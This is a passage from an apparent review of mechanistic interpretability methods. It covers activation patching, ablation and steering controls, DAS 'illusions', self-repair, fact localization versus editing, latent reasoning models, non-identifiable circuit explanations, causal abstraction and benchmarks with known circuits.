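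| Steering | Change in how often a behaviour occurs | This direction can influence the behaviour |

Each conclusion holds only for the prompts that the researcher tested, and with the rest of the run as it was.

Ablating a component doesn't show what it contributed. *CALR* (2026) examines latent reasoning models, which carry out intermediate steps in internal vectors instead of written text. One such model relied on having these vectors, but swapping in vectors from a different problem had little effect on its answers. The vectors seem to have worked as a general signal rather than containing the model's reasoning about each problem.

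Steering supports the weakest claim in the table. The model may use a different mechanism when nobody is intervening, as in Joshi and colleagues' refusal example.

### The choice of corruption and metric

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One replaces the key words with similar ones, as in the Colosseum example. The other adds noise, in the form of large random numbers, to the key words' embeddings. Kevin Meng and colleagues had used noise in 2022 to argue that language models recall facts mainly in the early and middle MLP layers.

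Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompts with noise, but the peak barely stood out when they replaced words instead. The noise peak was two to five times as high as the word-replacement peak, depending on how many layers they patched at once. They do not conclude that the noise results are wrong, and replacing words gave the more concentrated effect on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

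They also tried to rediscover the known circuit for the two-names task in GPT-2 small. When they measured effects by the probability of the right name, each kind of corruption found six of the 13 heads in the circuit's main classes, but not the same six. Noise missed all three "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the output, while replacement missed both heads that detect the repeated name.

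The metric also affects which components are found. Two heads in this circuit lower the score of the right name. With replaced words, measuring probability revealed only one of them, while measuring the logit difference revealed both. Probability can miss harmful components because the right answer's probability is often already near zero in the corrupted run and can't fall much further. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words and measuring the logit difference. Reporting only one combination still involves one of the undisclosed choices that Mahale found could change a circuit.

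### Controls

Suppose a researcher steers a model with a feature labelled "French" and it begins to write in French. If the label is right, several other predictions should hold.

Adding a random direction of the same length should not produce French. If the researcher changes a subspace of several dimensions, the random subspace should have the same number of dimensions. A single random direction is not enough because random controls can vary widely, as Alam found with sets of heads.

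A feature for an unrelated concept, matched for how active it usually is, is a stricter control than a random direction. Random directions in a large activation space mostly point where the model's activations vary little, so they may have weak effects whether or not the tested feature's label is correct. If a feature for cooking also makes the model write French, the effect is not specific to the "French" feature.

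Stronger steering should produce more French over some range, and subtracting the direction should make French less likely. An effect that appears only at extreme strengths is less informative, because the model may never produce such extreme activations on its own.

An intervention should change only the behaviour it targets. *PatchBench* (2026) tests for side effects by applying four intervention methods to 50 prompts on which each model had failed, then checking for damage on similar prompts and on MMLU, a general knowledge test. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, intervening on a proposed feature often affects several behaviours and may not produce the same change on similar inputs. A good average result can therefore hide many inputs on which steering failed or had a different effect.

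The researcher should also predict what will not change, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to leave exactly those parts unchanged. If the feature represents only the language, the model should give the same answer to a factual question, but in French. In the Dallas example, the "say a capital" features stayed active after the researchers suppressed "Dallas", which was evidence for two separate paths.

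### A patch that opens a new pathway

A researcher can patch an activation along a single direction, copying over only its value on that direction from another run. Many find the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the patch can work through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

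Their simplest example is a network that takes in a number *x*, computes three hidden values, *a* = *x*, *b* = 0 and *c* = *x*, and outputs 2*b* + *c*. The output always equals *x*, and only *c* carries the input to it. They call *a* disconnected because it varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and *b* dormant because it could affect the output but never varies.

Suppose we now run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from a run on 5, along the direction that combines *a* and *b* equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if the patch had replaced its record of the input, but *c* is still 1. The output changed because the patch used the difference in *a* between the two runs to raise *b* from 0 to 2.

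Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the two-names task. In the known circuit, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover heads in later layers use this signal to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier work had found no significant contribution from it. At least three-quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation are disconnected, because the MLP compresses 3,072 numbers into an output of 768.

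They used DAS to train one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how far each patch moved the logit difference away from the right name. At 100 per cent, the model on average prefers neither name.

| Patched part | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
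| MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction, part that name movers cannot read removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot affect the output reduced the direction's effect by more than two-thirds, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. If the direction were a signal the model normally uses, the removal should have made little difference. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects where the name movers attend was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

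A null model would have helped expose the problem, because when Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction in the MLP, and its effect was even stronger. New data would not have exposed it, since they had already tested the directions on sentences with different names, objects and templates.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many dimensions, and argue that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the small network, for example, both sides consider the direction of *c* faithful, but part of it is disconnected, because raising *c* by 2 and lowering *b* by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues removed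 that part, only 20 per cent of the effect remained, and the patched output was 1.8 instead of 5.

This counterexample is weaker than it looks. Removing part of a direction shortens it, but a patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. If we rescale the remaining part to length 1, the output is 5 again. The same happens with the direction that combines *a* and *b*, because the network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden space. The network is therefore too small for this test to distinguish the faithful direction from the misleading one, and the result has little bearing on an MLP with thousands of dimensions.

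Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the logit measure can show a shift of about 50 per cent when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half of the logit difference is a lot for one component, since three such components together would change the answer. They also ran an experiment on factual recall, in which they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction probably doesn't work for other facts.

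The two groups agree about where the signal is. When Wu and colleagues patched a trained direction in the residual stream after layer 8, the model gave the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent when they patched one in the MLP. Whatever we call the effect, a researcher who saw only the 46.7 per cent shift might have placed the signal in the wrong component.

### Later layers that compensate

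Ablation can produce the opposite error, in which an important component seems not to matter. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same after ablating individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the full range of the training data.

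The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. If a head normally adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit and later layers make up 1.5 of that after an ablation, the measured effect is only 0.5. Sometimes the later layers overcorrected, so removing a helpful head would appear to improve the answer.

A model can compensate for a removed head without a backup system that detects the damage. One cause that Rushing and Nanda identify is the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the last activation to a standard size. If removing a head makes the activation smaller, the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. In GPT-2 small, two heads normally suppress the name that the three name mover heads copy, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are ablated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39 per cent of the repair to these two heads.

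A small drop after an ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing. A researcher can also measure the component's direct effect, which is what it adds to the final logits without passing through later layers. If the direct effect is large and the ablation effect is small, self-repair is a likely explanation. The researcher can test this by ablating the suspected substitutes along with the component, much as Hu and colleagues silenced both hemispheres in their mice.

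### Activations outside their normal range

Noise, strong steering and setting a component to zero can all create activations that never occur on ordinary text. Later layers may then behave in ways unrelated to the researcher's claim. Zhang and Nanda give tentative evidence of this from a head in GPT-2 small's first layer. On clean prompts, the head attends from the second mention of a name to the first, which helps the model detect the repetition. When the researchers added noise to the name, this attention pattern largely disappeared, and patching made the head appear harmful. The head did not appear harmful when they replaced the name instead of adding noise.

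Replacing an activation with one from another ordinary prompt is safer than adding noise, but a patch along one direction combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and the result can be unlike either. In the small network, the patched values (3, 2, 1) could never occur naturally, because *b* is always zero without the patch. Researchers can check for this by comparing the patched activations with the range found on normal prompts. Makelov and colleagues did so for the layer 8 MLP, and found that its output depended only weakly on the order of the names before the patch, but strongly and in the opposite direction after it.

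### Locating a fact and editing it

If an intervention shows where a model stores a fact, we would expect that to be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues relied partly on this reasoning when they used causal tracing to choose the layers for their editing method, ROME. ROME makes a small change to the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, for instance that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject's name and then restores the activations of several layers at a time.

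Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the prediction separately for each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The prediction was that edits at a layer would work better for the facts that tracing had located there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

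This test is less severe than it seems, because ROME edits nearly always succeeded. Their average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within most layers for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same setup as tracing. The result also held when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of adding noise.

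Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. An edit at one layer could then override what other layers supply. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They show that a ROME edit is often close to an intervention along a single direction in the MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention's success score fell below 0.001 in every case. These edits may therefore also work by switching on a dormant pathway.

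A successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stored the fact. ROME succeeds almost as well at layers where causal tracing does not place the fact, so success is about as likely whether or not the fact is there. The failed prediction does not refute causal tracing either. Hase and colleagues think tracing measures where the model carries information about a fact, which may differ from where it is easiest to change the answer.

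### Testing latent thoughts

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these tests to two latent reasoning models, Coconut and CODI. Both feed internal vectors, called latent thoughts, back into the network before answering. Earlier researchers had decoded Coconut's latent thoughts, found several candidate routes through a graph, and concluded that the model was searching them in parallel. Others had decoded the intermediate results of arithmetic problems from CODI's latent thoughts.

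Aswal and colleagues trained versions of Coconut and CODI from GPT-2 small, along with a control model that had Coconut's training curriculum but used fixed learned tokens in place of thoughts. The control produced the same search pattern as Coconut. On arithmetic, it produced decodable intermediate results more often than CODI. The patterns were real, but feeding thoughts back into the model was not needed to produce them.

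The researchers then removed the thoughts, or the control's fixed tokens, and measured accuracy. The "mixed" version of Coconut was trained on a curriculum with partly shuffled stages.

| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
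| Fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut evidently needs its thoughts for arithmetic but not for the graph task, even though researchers had seen the search pattern on the graph task. Patching gave consistent results. On the graph task, restoring the clean thoughts in a corrupted run recovered none of the clean output. On arithmetic, in Coconut, its mixed version and CODI, restoring all the thoughts together recovered more than restoring the prompt positions did. *CALR* describes a model that similarly bypasses its thoughts, which are discrete codes. The model's accuracy stayed near 0.53 when the researchers swapped the codes between problems, and was still 0.51 when they deleted them.

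An ablation with no effect could also mean that the model has another way to solve the task when its thoughts are missing. To look for weaker influence, Aswal and colleagues found the directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive. They multiplied the thought's components along these directions by factors from 0 to 100, and did the same with an equal number of random directions. On the graph task, removing the components with a factor of 0 did not reduce accuracy, but high factors changed the answers of Coconut and the control model significantly more often than the same factors did along random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree, and that the categories "used" and "bypassed" are too crude.

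The graph result shows only that these directions can change the answer when amplified to many times their normal strength. A dormant direction can do the same, so the result does not show that they contribute at normal strength. The arithmetic results are more informative, because removing the sensitive directions reduced accuracy in every model, while removing random ones had no effect. Amplifying sensitive and random directions changed answers about equally often, so without the random control, the amplification results would have looked like evidence for the sensitive directions. Aswal and colleagues note that their interventions may push activations outside the normal range. They treat an effect on behaviour as necessary but not sufficient evidence for a mechanism, since more than one mechanism could produce the same effect.

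## Can several incompatible explanations pass the same tests?

An intervention can refute an explanation that predicts the wrong effect, but several explanations may predict the right effect. Researchers can then disagree about how the model works even when each of their explanations has passed every test they set.

In that case, the question of how the model works may not be identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this term exact by listing three choices that the researcher has to make: which questions to ask about the network (including questions about interventions), which explanations to allow (such as all circuits or all linear probes), and how to measure error. An explanation *e* then has the score

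*L*(*e*) = average of *D*(network's answer, answer according to *e*) over all the questions

where *D* is the error on one question. The task is identifiable if only one of the allowed explanations has the lowest score, ignoring differences that researchers have agreed don't matter.

A task can be unidentifiable because it is underspecified, meaning there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on 300 prompts, using activations of 768 numbers each. With more dimensions than prompts, infinitely many directions will normally separate the two labels perfectly, and two of them can predict different labels for the next prompt. More prompts would help, and so would allowing fewer explanations, for instance by limiting the probe's complexity.

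Overdetermination is a different problem, in which the network has several internal pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour. More prompts of the same kind don't help, because every pathway gives the right answer on all of them. The researcher needs a different kind of test, usually one that intervenes on one pathway at a time.

### Two pathways to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of overdetermination. A network takes an input *X*, which is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*. The output *Y* is 1 if at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, so *Y* always equals *X*.

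A researcher tests whether a circuit is faithful by setting every component outside it to 0 and comparing the output with the full network's. For the circuit {*A*}, this means setting *B* to 0, which leaves *Y* = *A* = *X*. The table shows this test for every possible circuit, and then two interventions on an input of 0. A circuit that omits a component implies that changing that component has no effect.

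| | Output when *X* = 0 | Output when *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, *A* set to 1 | *X* = 0, *B* set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {*A*} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {*B*} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {*A*, *B*} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, {*A*}, {*B*} and {*A*, *B*} are all perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {*A*, *B*}, the only one that correctly predicts the effects of interventions, and leaves a tie between {*A*} and {*B*}. No other general preference can break the tie, because swapping *A* and *B* leaves the network unchanged.

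Setting *A* to 1 rules out {*B*}, and setting *B* to 1 rules out {*A*}. If the researcher sets *B* to 1 in a tenth of the questions, and *X* is 0 half the time, then {*A*} has an error of at least 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while {*A*, *B*} has none. Ablating *A* in the full network would also have ruled out {*A*}, because when *X* is 1, the network still outputs 1 after the ablation, but {*A*} predicts 0.

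If at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can rule out some of the perfect explanations but can't add new ones. The example is easy because we know in advance that there are two pathways and where they are. In a large network, a pathway may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

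### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One is "at least one input is 1, but not both". Another is "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the second is 1 and the first isn't". They asked whether standard criteria would reveal which of these the network computes, and in which neurons.

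They tried two strategies. In one, they started from circuits, running each possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate whose value always matched the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, about 45,500 in total.

In the other strategy, they started from an algorithm and searched for neurons whose activations behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They tested only two algorithms on this network, and both fitted perfectly. There were 159 ways to map them onto the neurons, not counting mappings contained in a larger one.

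Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The largest of these numbers make the disagreement look greater than it is. The search wasn't limited to the smallest circuits, so a perfect circuit with a harmless extra connection counts as another circuit. Two explanations also count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. And the circuit criterion is weak, because it requires only the right output on four possible inputs with some noise added. The mappings are more troubling, because they passed a test based on interventions.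 Méloux and colleagues also report that selecting the sparsest explanations still left more than one.

Extrapolating from these networks to language models is hard. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on more logic gates at once, going from one gate to four. A language model learns a huge number of tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but it is also far larger, which might increase it. In a somewhat bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

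### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2 on the two-names task. They trained a mask that keeps some of the model's roughly 32,500 connections between components and sets the rest to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each ranked the right name higher on every prompt. They also found 20 good circuits, and one with just three connections. When any one of those three was excluded, the search could still find good circuits.

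Chen and colleagues argue that this differs from the backup behaviour researchers see after ablating a head, because many sufficient circuits coexist while the model is working normally. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. When they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model chose the right name 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, even though it still included all of the second circuit except the 96 shared connections. In the two-pathway example, by contrast, *B* still gives the right answer after *A* is gone. So either the shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off. In the latter case, the search may have constructed a way to do the task that GPT-2 doesn't normally use.

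Circuits can also look different without being rival explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different connections, which might suggest that the model copies rare tokens differently.

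The researchers then tested each circuit on the tokens used to find the others. The connections that seemed specific to one group of tokens helped on the other groups too. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests did distinguish the two rules. They concluded that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections.

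The way researchers run a circuit can hide this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, not just the connections that the search chose. In the copying task, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because the test included much of the model outside the circuit.

Differences between circuits sometimes reflect real differences in mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found on different variants of the same task, and a circuit from one variant was faithful on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. A researcher therefore has to run each circuit on the other's prompts, not just compare their diagrams, to tell whether two circuits are rival mechanisms or interchangeable.

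### Interchange interventions

The XOR study tests algorithms with interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), a measure from the theory of causal abstraction. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the algorithm's steps have the same effects as matching interventions on the network.

Suppose a network receives four symbols and has to say whether the two halves are alike, in the sense that both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm first computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two results. The researcher tests it as follows:

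1. Choose a base input, such as A A B B. Both pairs match, so the answer is "yes".
2. Choose a source input, such as A C D D, in which the left pair doesn't match.
3. In the algorithm, replace the base's value for "left pair matches" with the source's. The halves now differ, so the algorithm's answer becomes "no".
4. In the network, replace the part of the activation that supposedly represents "left pair matches" with the same part from the source run, and see whether the network also answers "no".

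IIA is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In the two-pathway example, setting *A* to 1 is an interchange intervention because *A* equals 1 on the source input *X* = 1.

The researcher also has to decide which part of the activation represents each step. An alignment map φ rewrites the activation *h* in new coordinates and assigns some of them to each step. The researcher swaps those coordinates, then reverses the map to get an ordinary activation back. DAS, the method that Makelov and colleagues criticised, trains this map to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. The map is usually a rotation, so each step corresponds to a few directions in activation space.

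A network can have a high IIA for more than one algorithm, as the XOR network did. A high IIA also may not show where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions can leave these locations undetermined.

### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map doesn't have to be a rotation. They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, it is possible to match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that performs the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

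- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers, the architecture behind language models, when their weights are random and calculations are exact. The third assumption can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can produce every possible output in practice.

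The proof works because each activation identifies its input. A sufficiently flexible map can in effect look up which inputs were used in a swap, compute the algorithm's output, and supply an activation that makes the network produce that output. A perfect IIA then shows only that the map has learned the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

The theorem proves that such a map exists but not that training can find it, so the paper also reports experiments. One used a small three-layer network on a numerical version of the matching-pairs task. When the map was limited to rotations, IIA dropped sharply at the third layer, and a researcher might have concluded that the network no longer represented the intermediate steps there. With a more flexible map (a reversible neural network), IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. It was above 80 per cent even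 for a network with random weights.

They also tested Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on the two-names task. Their algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learn this task, but with a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched an untrained version of every model. These untrained models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem occurs in practice even where the theorem doesn't apply. This is a stronger failure than a probe succeeding on a random network, because IIA is based on interventions.

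The experiments did not show that every algorithm can be matched in practice. One candidate for the matching task copied the first symbol and did everything else in a single step. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their flexible map, since the information appeared to be in the activations.

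Testing on new data revealed the problem in one case. The flexible maps worked on new sentences, but their IIA was low when the researchers tested them on names that weren't used in training. A map that captured the model's own representation of word order should have worked for any names. This check isn't sufficient, though, because Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction in GPT-2 did work with new names.

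### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to restrict the map, for example to rotations. When Sutter and colleagues used rotations on the 410-million-parameter model, IIA rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, as we would expect if the map were tracking something the model had learned. They lean towards reading this as support for the idea that models represent information linearly, but admit that they cannot justify that reading formally. The rotation sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a rotation may compute part of the answer itself.

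They advise using linear maps if there is reason to think the feature is linear. Otherwise the researcher has to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so. The same dispute arose over flexible probes.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences. This is some evidence that allowing only linear maps would miss little, but researchers have mostly searched with linear maps, which would not find non-linear representations.

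*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the hypothesised variable. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject ended up controlling whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations failed on tasks that needed more flexibility, while a more flexible class of linear maps made these false connections more likely. Restricting the map therefore reduces false matches, but researchers still need to check whether a match depends on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

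### Testing published circuits

If many circuits can pass a test, it helps to know how well the published ones do on stricter tests. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set out three criteria for an ideal circuit and a statistical test for each:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should perform the task as well as the full model. On random examples, each should outperform the other about half the time, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
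- **Independence.** Removing the circuit should remove the model's ability to do the task. The performance of what remains should then be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- **Minimality.** The circuit should have no unnecessary connections. The researchers add random paths to the circuit, measure the effect of cutting a connection in them, and check whether cutting each of the circuit's own connections has a larger effect.

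The tests covered six circuits. Two belong to small transformers that other researchers had compiled from a program, so the right circuit is known. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The fourth circuit performs the two-names task.

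| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, and the others come from smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the two-names circuit's, without making either circuit noticeably less faithful.

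Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than passing an ordinary significance test, because a circuit passes when the data fail to show a difference or a dependence. A small sample therefore makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

The researchers also ran easier tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The two-names and greater-than circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random connections from the rest of the model. The published circuits therefore contain something important, even though they don't meet the ideal criteria. Oddly, when the researchers replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, removing the greater-than or two-names circuit did more damage than removing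 the entire model. They conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it.

None of these tests checks whether a different circuit would have done equally well. Redundancy can also make the ideal criteria impossible to meet. In the two-pathway example, {*A*} reproduces the behaviour and has no unnecessary components, but removing it leaves *B*, which still does the task. Removing {*A*, *B*} destroys the behaviour, but that circuit isn't minimal, because removing either component alone doesn't change the output. No circuit in this example meets all three criteria. When a published circuit fails, the researchers may have found the wrong components, or the model may not have a single minimal circuit.

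### Does there have to be one answer?

On a realist view, a network implements a particular algorithm, and the aim is to discover it. If many explanations pass today's tests, a realist can reply that the tests are too weak. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the realist's claims then require identifiability, since only evidence that excludes the rival explanations can show which algorithm is the real one. A realist therefore has to name the plausible rivals, find an intervention for which they predict different results, and carry it out. It is legitimate to consider only a short list of candidates, or to allow only rotations as maps, but the uniqueness of the answer then depends partly on that assumption.

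Some incompatible explanations may be impossible to distinguish by experiment. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network agreed on every possible intervention, a realist would have to treat them as the same explanation or accept that the question of which is correct has no empirical answer. One intervention distinguishes the circuits {*A*} and {*B*}, so the problem does not arise for them.

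On a pragmatic view, an explanation is a tool for predicting or controlling the network, so it doesn't matter if other explanations work equally well. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this view settles the dispute over DAS, since its explanations can be useful even if they misdescribe the mechanism. But usefulness still has to be demonstrated, and the disputed direction in GPT-2's MLP was not much use for control because it rarely changed the model's answer. A useful result also needs a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with a null model.

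A pragmatist also has to say what the explanation is for, because rival explanations can be interchangeable for one purpose and not for another. Suppose that *Y* = 1 in the two-pathway network is an unwanted behaviour. Either circuit is good enough for monitoring, because reading *A* catches the behaviour as reliably as reading *B*. But if a developer trusts {*A*} and ablates *A* to remove the behaviour, it will continue through *B*.

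## What do models with a known answer reveal about error rates?

Nobody knows for certain which components GPT-2 uses for the two-names task. If a new method returns a different circuit from the published one, either could be wrong, so researchers can't use GPT-2 to count the method's mistakes. To measure how often a method misses something, they need models known to contain it. They also need models or components known to lack it, so they can measure the false positive rate.

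Some researchers build small networks around a circuit they chose. Others agree on shared tasks and scores for ordinary models. Still others train a language model to have a hidden trait, creating a "model organism", and test whether auditors can find the trait.

### Networks built around a circuit

Tracr, a tool released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know the circuit exactly. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled networks are very different from trained ones. No features are in superposition, and most weights and activations are zero, so a method could do well just by looking for whatever isn't zero.

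Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 transformers to carry out known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 came from compiled programs and one was a simplified version of the two-names circuit. They matched each step of a circuit's algorithm to a component of the network, and during training they penalised the network if an interchange intervention on that component gave a different output from the algorithm's.

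This penalty alone is not enough. In an invented example, the algorithm computes 3*x* + 2, and its one intermediate step, 3*x*, is matched to component *A*. The network has two further components, *B* = *x* and *C* = −*x*, and outputs *A* + *B* + *C* + 2. On an input of 1, it correctly outputs 5. If we swap in *A* from an input of 5, it outputs 17, as the algorithm would after the same swap. But if we instead swap in *B* from that input, the network outputs 9, although *B* is supposed to be outside the circuit and should not affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which applies whenever swapping a component outside the circuit changes the output. They trained their 16 main networks until the networks passed every swap of both kinds on the validation data.

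Even so, the answer is known only for some kinds of intervention. Replacing the activations of components outside the circuits with average values had little effect, but setting those activations to zero did have an effect. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable.

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to compare five ways of finding circuits. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time, recovered the true connections significantly better than plain attribution patching and two versions of subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the network. An earlier comparison on circuits that people had worked out by hand found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. ACDC did not differ significantly from EAP-IG, the version of attribution patching that averages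 the gradient. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a non-significant difference across only 16 networks is not enough to show that.

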